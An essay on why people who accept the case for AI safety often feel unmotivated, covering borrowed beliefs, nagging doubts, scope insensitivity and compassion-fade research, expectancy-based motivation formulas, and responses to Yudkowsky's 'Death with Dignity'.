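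Borrowing a belief is often sensible. Patients who trust a surgeon's judgement are usually well motivated to have the operation, but they borrow only the medical facts and already care about staying alive. Someone who borrows the whole verdict that AI safety matters most may have no concern of their own to connect it to. Bromwich uses Tyler Burge's thought experiment about a man who can identify sofas as well as anyone but believes they are works of art or religious objects, not really made for sitting on. She says that he can apply the word correctly and still not understand it. Similarly, a person could rank the world's problems in the approved order and explain each one without having made the judgement that the ranking expresses. An externalist would say that this person may well have made the judgement but lack the desire to act on it.

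People who borrow beliefs from others don't always lack motivation, either. Another commenter put the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next century at about 10%, but treated it as higher when making decisions because intelligent people he respected gave higher estimates. He still spent time on AI safety, partly because he found it interesting.

The remaining possibility is that the person has an objection they have never stated, perhaps even to themselves. They accept each step when asked, but something about the argument seems wrong to them. An observer can find it very hard to tell them apart from a borrower.

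### Ada-Maaria's unspoken objection

*How I failed to form views on AI safety* is Ada-Maaria's account of how, over about four years, she found one reason after another not to decide what she thought about AI risk. She was a data scientist with a master's degree in machine learning and five years of experience in the field, and she helped run the effective altruism group in Finland.

At first she said she didn't know enough to have an opinion. Then she decided she wasn't talented enough to work on the problem, and felt relieved when an 80,000 Hours podcast seemed to say that she would need a doctorate from a particular group at a top university. A student in her group heard the same passage and concluded that no doctorate was necessary. Later she told herself that other risks, such as engineered diseases, were more likely, but then noticed with some alarm that she believed only in the catastrophes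 she knew nothing about.

Other members of the group took their views from her. One had become less worried about AI because she knew the subject and didn't seem to think it was important. She decided to read until she understood why people were worried. *Superintelligence* made her take the risk less seriously. She preferred Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, but it didn't convince her.

She then joined an online course on AI safety and noticed that she felt relieved after each discussion, as though she had avoided being caught. She realised that she had been taking part as an "AI safety compatible" version of herself. She used the right slang, referred to the right reading, talked about AI safety as something "we" should work on, and raised only presentable doubts. She didn't voice her real intuitions, so nothing anyone said could change them.

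She had reasons to avoid reaching a conclusion. If AI risk was real, most of her teachers and colleagues were wrong, and if it wasn't, effective altruists had made an enormous mistake and she might have to leave a movement she loved. People often protect beliefs that mark them as members of a group. She admits that it would have been easiest to press a button and be convinced. So her motives favoured belief, although people usually suspect sceptics of not wanting to believe.

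She felt social pressure, but some of it came from her own expectations. She eventually asked her friends whether they would still like her if she gave up on the question and treated AI safety as unimportant. After a few hours of discussion, she learned that they would, and that they would still want her in the group, at least unless she actively worked against AI safety. She concluded that she was the one expecting herself to have a coherent opinion.

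Ada-Maaria found the idea of preventing human extinction very motivating, but she refused to let herself care about AI safety until she knew how important it was. Anyone who met her in the course might have mistaken her for an unmotivated believer and wondered why she never changed jobs.

### The case for exploring nagging doubts

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt thinks that protecting humanity from existential risk should be a top priority, but he encourages people to take doubts about this view seriously. His post *In favour of exploring nagging doubts about x-risk* grew out of a conversation with a respected professional who worked on existential risk. The issue did not move this person the way poverty or animal suffering did, and they felt a gap between the arguments they accepted and what seemed important.

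He gives two reasons for exploring the doubt. First, he expects people who use an argument to override their gut to be bad at judging which small things matter from day to day, even if the argument is right about the larger question. A researcher convinced only by argument might choose the right field and then spend a year on a pointless project. Second, writing about a doubt helps everyone, because others need to hear a sound doubt and people who share a mistaken one can see why it is wrong.

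He thinks this is especially necessary for AI. Because people encounter existential risk only through explicit arguments, they easily forget that they may know relevant things they have never put into words. A community that encourages its members to take arguments seriously can also discourage them from taking anything else seriously.

The response to Ada-Maaria's account supports the second reason. She had been afraid to admit her doubts about *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible* to people such as the designer of her course, but he replied that he didn't find the books very persuasive himself. He also rewrote a passage in the course materials that she had criticized for describing an AI as "deceiving" people when human evaluators had merely misjudged what they saw.

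A commenter on *In favour of exploring nagging doubts about x-risk*, who works on existential risk full time, mostly agrees with Cotton-Barratt and guesses that his own picture of the problem is importantly wrong. But he doubts that analysis can settle the matter, because the situation is too complex for anyone to think through fully. He also worries about people who examine their doubts and never do any work. A plumber inherits a business model tested by earlier plumbers, and an employee in a large firm can leave strategy to the managers, but people in AI safety mostly have to work out for themselves what is worth doing. They can spend too much time on this as well as too little.

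### Whether the gut knows something

A nagging doubt may reflect something a person knows but hasn't yet put into words. It may also just be the slowness that Carlsmith describes, in which case the feeling ought to catch up with the argument. The two feel much the same but call for opposite responses.

If someone lacks motivation because of a doubt based on knowledge, the doubt should become an objection when they try to state it, and a good answer should weaken it. When their feelings are just slow to catch up with their beliefs, they have no objection to state, and a good answer doesn't change how they feel. Some direct experience is more likely to, as it did for Carlsmith. Being more afraid of nuclear war than of AI is poor evidence of a hidden objection, since nuclear war is easier to picture.

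Gut judgements also deserve more weight when someone has made many of them and found out which were wrong. Ada-Maaria had spent years estimating what machine learning could do for clients, so her intuition about the systems of the time was probably good. But her job rewarded caution, as she recognised, and she had little feedback on what much larger systems would do several years later, so her intuition about them could have been badly calibrated.

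### Checks a person can run

Cotton-Barratt suggests that people name their fears, then talk or write about them. Ada-Maaria began by texting a friend that she had a strange feeling about AI safety that wasn't ordinary disagreement, and she started writing to find out what it was. It helps if the listener isn't trying to win the argument. She disliked it when people answered a question with a link, and wanted someone to explain their own beliefs. In the comments on *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, she recalls a mathematics professor who told students that "I did not understand anything" was a valid question. Accepting such questions would improve most conversations about AI risk, since people tend to keep quiet about doubts that don't sound clever.

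Estimating the probability of each step in an argument can quickly show which step someone doubts. Otto, another commenter, proposed splitting the risk into three probabilities: that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives within 100 years, that it then leads to superintelligence, and that superintelligence then destroys humanity. He gave 50%, 70% and 40%. Ada-Maaria gave 1%, 99% and 80%.

Otto: 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.40 = 14%

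Ada-Maaria: 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.80 = about 0.8%

She was more pessimistic than Otto about both later steps. If she had shared his 50% for the first step, her total would have been about 40%, nearly three times his. After years of confusion, a short exchange showed that they disagreed mainly about whether anyone would build AGI. Both were guessing, and she thought less general systems might be dangerous too, which the calculation leaves out. But she could revisit a doubt in this form as AI improved. She gave her 1% in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT, and said writing it down would let her see later whether she had changed her mind.

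A person can then ask whether they would bet at the odds they named. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance should be willing to risk $10 to win anything over $90. If they would refuse the bet even with $200 to win, they either dislike gambling or really put the chance below about 5%. For AI risk, the bet has to be about a step well before extinction, such as whether an AI system will be able to do a month of their own work by a certain date.

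Another test is to imagine a friend with the same skills and savings asking whether to take a job in AI safety. Someone who would say yes without hesitation, but wouldn't take it themselves, probably believes the argument and has another reason for turning the job down, such as exhaustion or fear of losing an income. Someone who would hesitate may find their objection by finishing the sentence "I'm not sure you should, because". Someone who could only tell the friend what 80,000 Hours recommends has probably taken the belief from others. They can check by asking how convinced they would still be if the people they trust changed their minds.

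One commenter who works on AI safety told Ada-Maaria that she didn't have to reach a view at all and could do something else useful. She preferred to keep trying, but this is sound advice for many people who have an unresolved doubt and other good work to do, and who don't need to spend four years on the question.

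## What the size of the problem does to motivation

People who argue for working on AI safety usually begin with the number of lives at stake. An AI catastrophe could kill all eight billion people alive and prevent the birth of everyone who might have come later. Such a number often hardly moves even people who have examined their belief in this danger and confirmed that they hold it. In some experiments, people cared less as the number of victims grew. Other people say the size of the problem is what excites them about it.

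### A hundred times as many birds

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Exxon expected officials to use public surveys to put a price on the damage, so it hired economists to find out whether such surveys could be trusted. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues surveyed 1,205 adults at two shopping malls in Georgia for *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992). Respondents read about ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States, where migrating waterfowl land and die, and about a plan to cover the ponds with wire nets. They then wrote down how much their household would pay for the nets. A third of the respondents read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, a third read 20,000, and a third read 200,000.

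The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. On average, people offered 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds, and the economists couldn't distinguish even that difference from chance in most of their tests.

This is a standard example of scope insensitivity, the tendency of concern to grow far less than the number of victims. A common explanation is that people picture one bird covered in oil and decide how much to pay based on how that picture makes them feel. They picture the same bird whether 2,000 or 200,000 are at risk, much as they picture the same electric shock whether its chance is 1% or 99%.

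Exxon stood to gain if such surveys proved unreliable, although Kevin Boyle, one of the economists, later wrote that the company did not pressure the team. The averages also leave out about 29% of the answers, including refusals and some extremely high bids, and nobody had to pay what they bid. In a companion survey about oil spills, 34% of people asked whether they would pay $1,000 said yes, but only 3% of those who could name their own figure named one that high. The dollar amounts are therefore a poor guide to what people would actually pay, but they may still roughly indicate how strongly people felt.

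A simple formula shows what scope insensitivity could mean for AI risk. Suppose that felt concern is proportional to the number of deaths, N, raised to the power 0.3. The exponent is invented for illustration. An exponent of 1 would mean that concern keeps pace with the deaths, and an exponent of 0 that it ignores them. At 0.3, concern roughly doubles each time the deaths increase tenfold. Eight billion deaths are 8,000 times as many as one million, and

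8,000^0.3 ≈ 15

so they feel only about 15 times as bad. By the standard of the bird study, 0.3 is generous. It would have taken the average answer from $80 to nearly $320, and the rise to $88 implies an exponent of about 0.02.

Feelings like these can draw someone to the option that saves far fewer people. A 1% chance of preventing eight billion deaths saves 80 million people on average, 80 times as many as preventing one million deaths for certain. Someone whose concern follows the formula feels 15 times as strongly about eight billion deaths as about one million. If they discount correctly for the odds, the 1% chance moves them only 0.15 times as much as the certain option (15 × 0.01), so they feel drawn nearly seven times as strongly to preventing the million deaths. They could agree that AI safety matters more than malaria and still find malaria much more moving.

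### When more victims get less sympathy

The psychologist Paul Slovic thinks concern sometimes falls as the number of victims rises, whereas in the formula it grows slowly but never falls. He calls this loss of feeling "psychic numbing" and suggests that sympathy may peak at a single victim, start to fade at two, and eventually collapse when the victims are only a statistic.

Slovic and three colleagues found that people valued saving a life less when it was part of a larger tragedy. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) later illustrated this with a woman whose life a donation could save. If 87 other people were also in danger, donors would probably give less to save her, although she would gain just as much.

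The experiments in *Compassion Fade* test whether the decline begins at two. In one, 208 students at a Swedish university read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl, or Moussa, a nine-year-old boy, or both. Those who read about one child said they would give an average of 37.7 Swedish crowns out of a possible 70, while those who read about both said they would give 26.3. The gap was much smaller with real money. Another 168 students, who had just earned 70 crowns, gave an average of 24.5 to one child and 21.5 to two. That difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which checks only whether two children got less.

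In one study, 107 students saw appeals for one, two and eight children while sensors recorded activity in the cheek muscle that people use to smile. Average donations fell from 24.9 crowns for one child to 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight, and the muscle became less active too. The researchers took this as a sign that people got less of a warm glow from helping a larger group.

The decline disappeared when the children seemed to belong together. In a further experiment, 131 students were split into groups, and they offered an average of 31.8 crowns for a single child and 20.0 for eight unrelated children. When the same eight appeared in one photograph as a family, the average offer was 32.1. Each group had only about 26 students, so the exact figures mean little, but the family was offered about the same as the single child.

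Västfjäll and colleagues also asked 559 American students to choose between two plans for dealing with a leaking chemical train. Under one plan, either 40 or 60 people would die, with equal odds, and under the other, either 150 or none. About half chose the second plan, despite its higher average toll. When the researchers replaced "none" with one engineer, John Davis, and showed his picture, only 34% chose that plan. One student explained that "one specific death made it seem all too real." But the change also removed any chance that nobody would die, which many students had found attractive. The study had no version in which one unnamed person died, so we can't tell how much of the effect was sympathy for Davis.

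Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne explain compassion fade differently. They found that people feel worse as the number of victims rises and try to control the feeling by turning their attention elsewhere. On this account, people may feel little about large numbers of victims because they expect to be overwhelmed and protect themselves. The Swedish results don't fit this very well. Unpleasant feelings tended to rise a little with the number of children, but they did not predict how much people gave, whereas the loss of pleasant feelings did. Still, someone contemplating their own death and their children's has much more reason to look away than someone deciding whether to donate a few crowns.

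### Which findings have held up

Other researchers have had trouble repeating some of the best-known results in this area. In *The “Identified Victim” Effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) concluded that a name and a picture make people more willing to help mainly when there is a single victim. A close replication with 1,835 American adults found no such pattern. Participants offered around $3 on average from an imaginary $5, whether the money was for one sick child or eight. Many offered the full $5, so the $5 limit could have hidden a difference, but probably not a large one.

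Psychologists use the term "identifiable victim effect" for the broader claim that people help a particular person more readily than a statistic. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reported that people who were taught about this inconsistency gave less to an identified victim and no more to statistical victims. But *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) repeated that work and found no sign of the basic effect. Its estimate was zero, and the top of the margin of error would explain only about 0.3% of the variation in giving. An older meta-analysis of 41 results had found a weak correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. Maier and colleagues reanalysed its studies, allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, and put the correlation at 0.002.

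None of this directly refutes the Swedish experiments, but those were small and closely related to the ones that failed, so compassion fade is now doubtful. The evidence for scope insensitivity is stronger. The Americans offered about the same sum for eight children as for one. A huge number therefore probably adds very little to what someone considering AI safety would feel about a much smaller disaster. The evidence that it makes them care less is much weaker.

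Results for donations may also be a poor guide to AI safety, much of which is research or policy work. Researchers who measure support for policies have generally found that statistics persuade people better than a single victim's story.

### Why the scale excites some people

Kat Woods, who worked on AI safety at the organisation Nonlinear, is surprised when people tell her that they are convinced by the case for AI safety but not motivated. She explained her own enthusiasm to the writer Amber Dawn Ace. *Four reasons I find AI safety emotionally compelling* (Woods and Ace, 2022) begins with the scale of what AI could change.

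As a child, Woods wanted to save the world, but she scaled down her ambitions when she found out how hard it is to change anything. She went into global health, where even an extremely successful career might have reduced infant mortality by a percent or two in one country. Later she felt most drawn to animal welfare, where she could hope to win slightly better conditions for some American chickens, but factory farms and the suffering of wild animals would remain. Thinking about so much pain crushed her, and she knew any improvement she made would be tiny compared with what was left.

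AI brought back her childhood ambition. She thinks that if people manage to build a superintelligent AI that shares human values, it could end poverty, war, oppression and perhaps all suffering. She doesn't think any other cause offers anything comparable.

Her second reason follows from this. Effective altruists pick one problem and set the rest aside, which Woods used to find painful. While working on poverty and animals, she would think of domestic abuse, depression, North Korea, or the lobsters in restaurant tanks, and have to tell herself to stay focused. Now when she remembers one of these problems, she no longer has to mourn it because she thinks AI could fix it, which makes her want to work harder.

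The first commenter on Woods's post said it gave off "suspicious convergence vibes", especially the part about not having to choose. Effective altruists use "suspicious convergence" for the convenient discovery that the best option by one standard is also the best by another. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the most important cause also spared the people working on it every painful trade-off. Another commenter replied that Woods was describing what motivates her, not arguing that anyone should choose AI safety. On this view, someone who has already chosen a cause for good reasons can draw energy from thoughts that would not have justified the choice.

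The reply is right about the post's purpose, but a motive is hard to keep separate from a judgement for long. A third commenter noticed that believing AI would make every other cause redundant led her to give less weight to whether the problem can be solved at all. She asked how long someone would go on working on a supposed silver bullet after it had begun to look impossible. She advised people to use these motives only after writing down why they work on AI and what would be a reason to stop. That seems sensible, since someone who has stopped grieving over poverty because they expect a future AI to help has a lot to lose by concluding that it won't.

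Preventing an AI catastrophe would not necessarily end poverty, because a powerful AI might do exactly what its owners want, and they might have no interest in the poor. Even in the best case, a future AI can't help the lobster in the tank today. Woods's thought that AI "could" fix these things is reasonable, but it justifies less relief than she seems to get from it.

The vision doesn't inspire everyone, either. One reader of *Four reasons I find AI safety emotionally compelling* tried to take comfort in it, but the extra details made the subject feel less real. Usually they could picture only a kind of digital asteroid heading for Earth. Over a few months in 2022, after reading a very pessimistic essay and watching AI improve, they had come to feel the danger, and it was mostly devastating. They were grateful to be making it feel unreal again, mainly by reading less about AI. Dulling the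 feeling in this way is very close to what Cameron and Payne describe. The reader also mentioned other mental health problems at the time, which may have made the feeling worse.

### Acting on the numbers without the feeling

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, thinks people should stop waiting for a feeling that matches the size of the problem. In *On caring*, he says that being told a million Earths would fit inside the star Sirius would feel like a lot, and that a billion would feel much the same. He thinks his "care-o-meter" works for up to about 150 people, and he doubts that anyone has a better one. He believes famous altruists feel no more than other people do but have learned not to trust the feeling when the numbers are large. He compares this to courage, which means doing the right thing while afraid.

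His main example is Daniel, a student who meets someone collecting money for oiled birds after the Deepwater Horizon spill. Daniel imagines finding one of the birds on a beach and decides that he would spend three minutes washing it, or pay $3 for somebody else to do it. He knows that his feelings won't keep up with thousands of birds, so he multiplies. The answer horrifies him, because he apparently cares about the birds to the extent of $50,000 or two months' hard work. (At $3 a bird, $50,000 covers about 16,700 birds. At three minutes each they would take him more than 830 hours, or nearly 14 hours a day for two months, so the work would be hard indeed.)

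Then he applies the same method to hunger, war, disease and the future of humanity, and realises that he cares about them far more than he has the money or time to express. He ends up giving nothing to the birds because other problems are more urgent. Before the calculation he would have ignored the birds because he didn't see them as his problem, whereas now he sees every problem as his and has to choose among them.

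The weak point in Daniel's argument is the $3, which he gets by consulting the same feelings he is about to overrule. He would get a very different answer if he started with the value of all the birds together. The people at the Georgia malls who offered $88 for 200,000 birds valued each one at less than a twentieth of a cent, while at Daniel's price the same birds would be worth $600,000. Multiplication can't settle whether a person's feelings are right about one bird or about 200,000, and one of Soares's readers said he wouldn't spend $3 or any significant time on a single bird. The argument is much stronger for people, because hardly anyone thinks a human life loses its value when many others are in danger.

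Some people also reject the multiplication even for human beings. *On 'On Caring'* praises Soares's essay but does not share many of the intuitions behind it. It values how well people are living more than how large a civilisation is, and prefers a thriving society of 10,000 to a dysfunctional one of a million. Someone with these values could be less moved than Soares by the loss of a vast future population without being numb, and exercises in feeling large numbers wouldn't change their values.

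Soares offers no evidence about what famous altruists feel. His advice depends on emotion more than it first appears to. Daniel acts after "growing horror", and Soares says that changing the world takes a sort of desperation as well as the belief that one should. Daniel feels something about the result of his sum, even though he doesn't feel the weight of every bird. A person who does the same sum about AI and feels nothing can still follow the advice, since applying for a job or setting up a monthly donation doesn't require horror. The advice will help them less with the hundreds of small decisions in a working week, where Owen Cotton-Barratt expects people who override their gut to go wrong.

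### When size discourages and when it inspires

How the size of a problem affects motivation depends largely on how a person compares the good they could do with the whole problem. Studies have found that compassion declines as help reaches a smaller share of the victims, and Woods describes this happening to her in animal welfare, where each chicken she might help reminded her of all those she couldn't. AI is at least as large a problem, but she imagines a solution that would cover all of it, so its size motivates her. This works only for people who think they could contribute to the solution, and anyone who believes that one person can't matter will find a larger problem more discouraging.

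A large number also moves people more when they see it as one thing. The Swedish students offered as much to a family of eight as to a single child. The reader who would not pay to save one bird said he did care about mass bird deaths and threats to a whole species. Human extinction might move some people more if they see it as the end of a single story, with its languages, songs and family names, than as eight billion separate deaths. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI risk.

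Vivid stories also motivate people to give. People gave more than $4 billion after Hurricane Katrina, a disaster with thousands of victims, and Västfjäll and colleagues attribute such generosity partly to dramatic news coverage of individual survivors. The donations were still small compared with the more than $250 billion of damage the storm did. A future AI catastrophe has no survivors yet whose stories could motivate people in this way.

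People already committed to a cause may be less easily numbed by large numbers. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* found the decline in concern only among people who did not consider themselves environmentalists. Commitment may have prevented the decline among environmentalists, or people whose concern doesn't fade as the numbers grow may be more likely to become environmentalists. In either case, a speaker who opens with eight billion deaths may move committed listeners but not newcomers.

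Someone in low spirits should probably not dwell on the numbers at all, as the reader who felt devastated found out. For others, the numbers are most useful when deciding what to work on, because our feelings about one million and eight billion deaths are too similar to guide that choice. Afterwards they can think about fewer people, since Soares says that our feelings work for numbers like ten or twenty.

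## The perceived chance of making a difference

Issa Rice, in *Nobody understands what makes people snap into AI safety*, treats "it seems impossible" as too easy an excuse for doing nothing. But it may often accurately describe what stops people. Someone can believe in the danger, feel strongly about it and still not work on it, because they don't think their work would change anything.

Psychologists call a person's estimate of the chance that their effort will achieve its aim "expectancy". According to expectancy-value theories, people weigh a course of action by multiplying its expectancy by how much they value the result. If the expectancy is zero, so is the product, however many lives are at stake.

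### A formula for motivation

The simple product ignores how long people have to wait for the result. Steel and König (2006), in *Integrating Theories of Motivation*, added this by bringing in research on how people discount delayed rewards. In its simplest form, their formula is

motivation = expectancy × value / (1 + impulsiveness × delay)

Expectancy runs from 0 to 1. Value is how satisfying the person expects the result to be, which may have little to do with the number of lives it would save. Delay is the time until the result arrives, and impulsiveness is how sensitive the person is to delay. The 1 keeps motivation from becoming infinite when there is no delay. Steel and König use an unspecified constant instead.

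Suppose a researcher has an impulsiveness of 0.5, with delay measured in months. She is starting a two-year project that she thinks has a 2% chance of making AI safer, and success has a felt value of 100 for her. Her motivation for the project is

0.02 × 100 / (1 + 0.5 × 24) = 2 / 13 ≈ 0.15

She also wants to get the project's first experiment running within a month. She gives that a 60% chance, and it has a felt value of only 8:

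0.6 × 8 / (1 + 0.5 × 1) = 4.8 / 1.5 = 3.2

These numbers are invented, but they show how someone can be about 21 times as motivated by a working experiment as by the purpose of the whole project. Most of the difference comes from the delay, since without it the scores would be 2 and 4.8. Telling her that the project is more important than she thought would hardly help, because the project's felt value would have to rise from 100 to about 2,080 to match the experiment. If felt value grows as slowly as concern did in the earlier illustration of scope insensitivity, the project would have to affect about 25,000 times as many people for that to happen.

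Steel and König built the formula from older theories and did not test it on new data. The part about delay has the best support, because a curve of this shape usually fits people's choices between earlier and later rewards better than the alternatives. The part about expectancy and value has less support. Steel and König cite a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) that found the product of the two often predicts behaviour over time rather weakly, and less well than people's stated intentions do. They think adding delay largely solves this problem.

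In *Only a matter of time*, Janson (2024) used computer log files to test the theory on university students preparing for an exam. Unlike an exam, AI safety work usually has no fixed date or final mark, so the formula is probably more useful for identifying what may be missing than for predicting what anyone will do.

An older version of the theory, by Victor Vroom, divides expectancy into the chance of completing an action and the chance that the action will bring the desired result. Steel and König leave out this division because it may make predictions worse, but it can help show what is discouraging someone. The researcher's 2% might come from a 50% chance of finding a useful method and a 4% chance that such a method prevents any harm. More training could raise the 50%, but the 4% depends mostly on companies, governments and other researchers, so encouraging her to believe in her own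 abilities would do little to raise it.

### Working without feedback

Crash tests give car makers a fairly good picture of what would happen on the road, but nobody can safely run the equivalent test on an AI system able to overpower humanity. A weaker system's good behaviour may be little evidence of how a stronger one would behave. Some researchers think this lack of feedback is the central fact about alignment research, the branch of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Even if no catastrophe happens, nobody will know whether a particular paper helped to prevent it.

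Someone who puts her chance of making a difference at 2% but never sees results has little evidence for whether that estimate should be 10% or zero. Milestones give her something to aim for in the meantime, but she could meet them for years without making anyone safer, because an experiment can work even if the project doesn't help. At least some of her milestones should therefore be tests that the project could fail, even though these will be less pleasant to work towards.

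Fast AI progress creates further doubts. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that many researchers feel they have to work inside AI companies to study the most advanced models. The researcher David Krueger says that work done without access to those models feels less relevant to some. But access varies within the companies, according to Transformer, and some employees report having little more than academics do. The time it takes to write papers also puts off researchers who expect human-level AI soon.

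In the formula, an earlier date for advanced AI affects motivation in opposite ways. If the researcher's work would pay off in two years rather than ten, the denominator falls from 61 to 13, so she should feel more motivated. But she also has less time to achieve anything. If her expectancy falls from 2% to about 0.4%, the two changes cancel out.

Automated safety research could have a similarly mixed effect. Someone who expects AI systems to do her job in a year may see no point in a slow project, while someone who uses them as assistants may think she can finally finish it. Nobody seems to have measured which reaction is more common among safety researchers.

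### Not knowing whether one helps or harms

Some people worry more about making things worse than about achieving nothing. One effective altruist says they stay out of AI mainly because they feel clueless about what the right action would be. They think there is a fairly strong argument that effective altruists have already increased the danger. Another person nearly left AI safety over the same worry and spent months on the question, which set off a small identity crisis. Their example of a well-meant action with doubtful effects was the funding of OpenAI by Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Joe Carlsmith worked.

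The full version of Steel and König's formula helps to explain why this sort of doubt is so discouraging. It counts possible losses separately from possible gains, and people generally give losses more weight. Suppose someone thinks their work has a 30% chance of doing good, a 28% chance of doing equal harm, and otherwise no effect. On balance it is slightly worth doing. But if they feel harm twice as strongly as good, and the good has a value of 100, the top of the fraction is

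0.30 × 100 − 0.28 × 200 = −26

This person feels repelled by the work, even though its expected effect is the same as a project with a 2% chance of doing good and no chance of doing harm. Hearing how much is at stake would strengthen that feeling, because higher stakes make the possible harm larger as well as the possible good.

The person who nearly left gives two reasons for staying. The first is that people will build advanced AI anyway, and a fairly small number of them will decide how it goes. Most of those few will care less about humanity and will have thought less carefully about what could help, so dropping out helps nobody. The second is that looking for actions that reliably help is worthwhile even if there is a 99% chance that nobody can identify them and only a 1% chance of finding a few.

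The first reason is weaker than it sounds. Other people's carelessness doesn't show that one's own work helps, and many people who have made matters worse probably thought they were the careful ones. Searching for reliable actions is easier to defend, provided someone eventually acts on the results.

In *A simple argument for trying less hard*, Schmied suggests reducing effort when it is unclear whether the work helps, partly because intense effort can distort a person's judgement. Another response is to choose work that is unlikely to do much damage if it fails. One rationalist advises against getting too clever, and recommends promoting alignment research, persuading friends, volunteering for an existing project, and avoiding complicated schemes against AI companies. This reduces the 28%, though it isn't entirely safe, since research can have unintended uses.

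### The children who could not be helped

People can also get less satisfaction from helping when they think about those they can't help. Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015) named this effect in *Pseudoinefficacy*, arguing that people wrongly feel ineffective because they can't help everyone in need. In their first experiment, 94 Swedish students had each just earned 70 crowns and could give some of it to a hungry child. Students who read about one child gave an average of 26.5 crowns. Those who read about two children, only one of whom would get the money, gave 20.2.

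The students shown two children did not know which one they would be helping, which might have discouraged them. In the next experiment, some participants therefore saw one named girl they could help and six other children they could not. These participants expected less of a "warm glow", the good feeling that comes from helping, than participants who saw the girl alone (2.5 against 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 7).

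In a larger experiment, 543 Americans rated warm glow on a scale from 0 to 100. The average for helping one child was 54.9 when that child appeared alone, 50.8 when there was one other child they couldn't help, and 47.1 when there were six. But when people could help two children, adding a third they couldn't help made no clear difference. In separate groups, the average was 55.8 without the third child and 60.4 with the third child, although people who rated both situations reported slightly less warm glow when the third child was included.

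Västfjäll and colleagues then replaced the six children with other pictures. Plain shapes had no clear effect on warm glow, but unpleasant pictures, such as one of a shark, lowered it about as much as the children had. This suggests that seeing the other children lowered warm glow by making people feel bad, not by making them calculate what share of the problem they could solve.

The evidence is limited. Only the first experiment measured giving, and the paper describes students putting coins in an envelope but later calls the donations hypothetical. The fall in ratings from 54.9 to 47.1 is small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. Some of the researchers also worked on the compassion fade experiments, and closely related experiments have failed to replicate.

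If the effect is real, someone who has just improved a test for deceptive behaviour in AI systems might lose her pleasure in that progress by reading about five other dangers the test does not address. It would make sense to save such reading for days when she is choosing what to work on.

However, a fed child benefits whether or not the child next door is fed. The benefit of solving one AI safety problem may depend on solving the others too, because a failure in any one of them may be enough for a catastrophe. If four other problems also need solutions, and each independently has a 50% chance of getting one, then solving the fifth still leaves humanity with only about a 6% chance (0.5 to the power of 4) of avoiding catastrophe. In that case, a researcher has good reason to feel discouraged by the other four.

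### "Death with Dignity"

In the 2026 survey of people working on the world's largest problems, 29% reported depression or hopelessness. Some people in AI safety have tried to find a way of thinking that keeps them working even if they don't believe success is likely.

The best-known pessimistic assessment came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations. In his post "Death with Dignity", published on 1 April 2022, he wrote that humanity obviously would not solve alignment or even try very hard. He argued that since survival was out of reach, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. The date led some readers to ask whether he was joking. A later clarification, which Yudkowsky endorsed, said that the title was a joke, and so was an answer near the end implying that the whole post was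 a joke.

He measures dignity in bits, and each doubling of humanity's odds of survival adds one bit. The odds are the chance that humanity survives divided by the chance that it does not. Going from a 0.001% chance of survival to 0.002% adds one bit, the same as going from 33% to 50%. He admits that it is hard to feel motivated about the smaller change, which is a move from 0% to 0% when rounded to whole percentages.

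*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains that people who care about a goal but think they have no decent chance of achieving it often do nothing, when they should do whatever has the best chance. They could change their psychology, which is very hard. They could persuade themselves that success is likely, but a false belief tends to spoil a person's other judgements. Or they could replace the goal of survival with the goal of improving the odds of survival, which is what Yudkowsky recommends. In the formula, this replaces a goal with an expectancy near zero with one that a good researcher might expect to achieve this year.

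Counting bits can favour the worse of two plans. Suppose one plan would give humanity a 0.5% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to give 0.1% or 1%. The second plan is better because its average chance is 0.55%. But its average number of bits is the same as that of a plan sure to give a 0.32% chance, so someone trying to maximise dignity would choose the first. Counting bits also treats very unequal gains as equal. Moving from 33% to 50% adds about one bit, as does moving from 0.001% to 0.002%, but the first move adds nearly 17,000 times as much to the chance of survival.

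Readers also disagreed about how the slogan affects people. One cried over the post. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, found the slogan depressing because "dying with dignity" made him think of terminally ill patients accepting their deaths. He had also just spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. He took his alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly looks for any draw that could still win the game (an "out") and plays as though it will come. Ladish thinks this is the same strategy as Yudkowsky's, with a better feeling attached.

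Several people who commented on Ladish's post thought his slogan had dangers of its own. A card player knows what is left in the deck, but nobody knows all of humanity's outs, and a person pursuing one may ruin others they haven't noticed. A hundred people each playing to a different out could easily get in each other's way. One commenter defended "dignity" by arguing that people are better at sensing which of two plans is more dignified than at judging which is less likely to end in extinction.

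The only evidence for either slogan is people's reports of how it made them feel, and those reports conflict. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* drew the sensible comment that people who find the mindset helpful will use it and the rest won't. But someone who already feels hopeless may not be in a good position to try it out.

### Acting for the worlds where effort matters

Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, divides the future into worlds where humanity is doomed whatever anyone does, worlds where AI was never going to be a serious problem, and worlds where effort could make the difference. She lets herself feel sad about the doomed worlds but acts as if she lives in a world where she can help.

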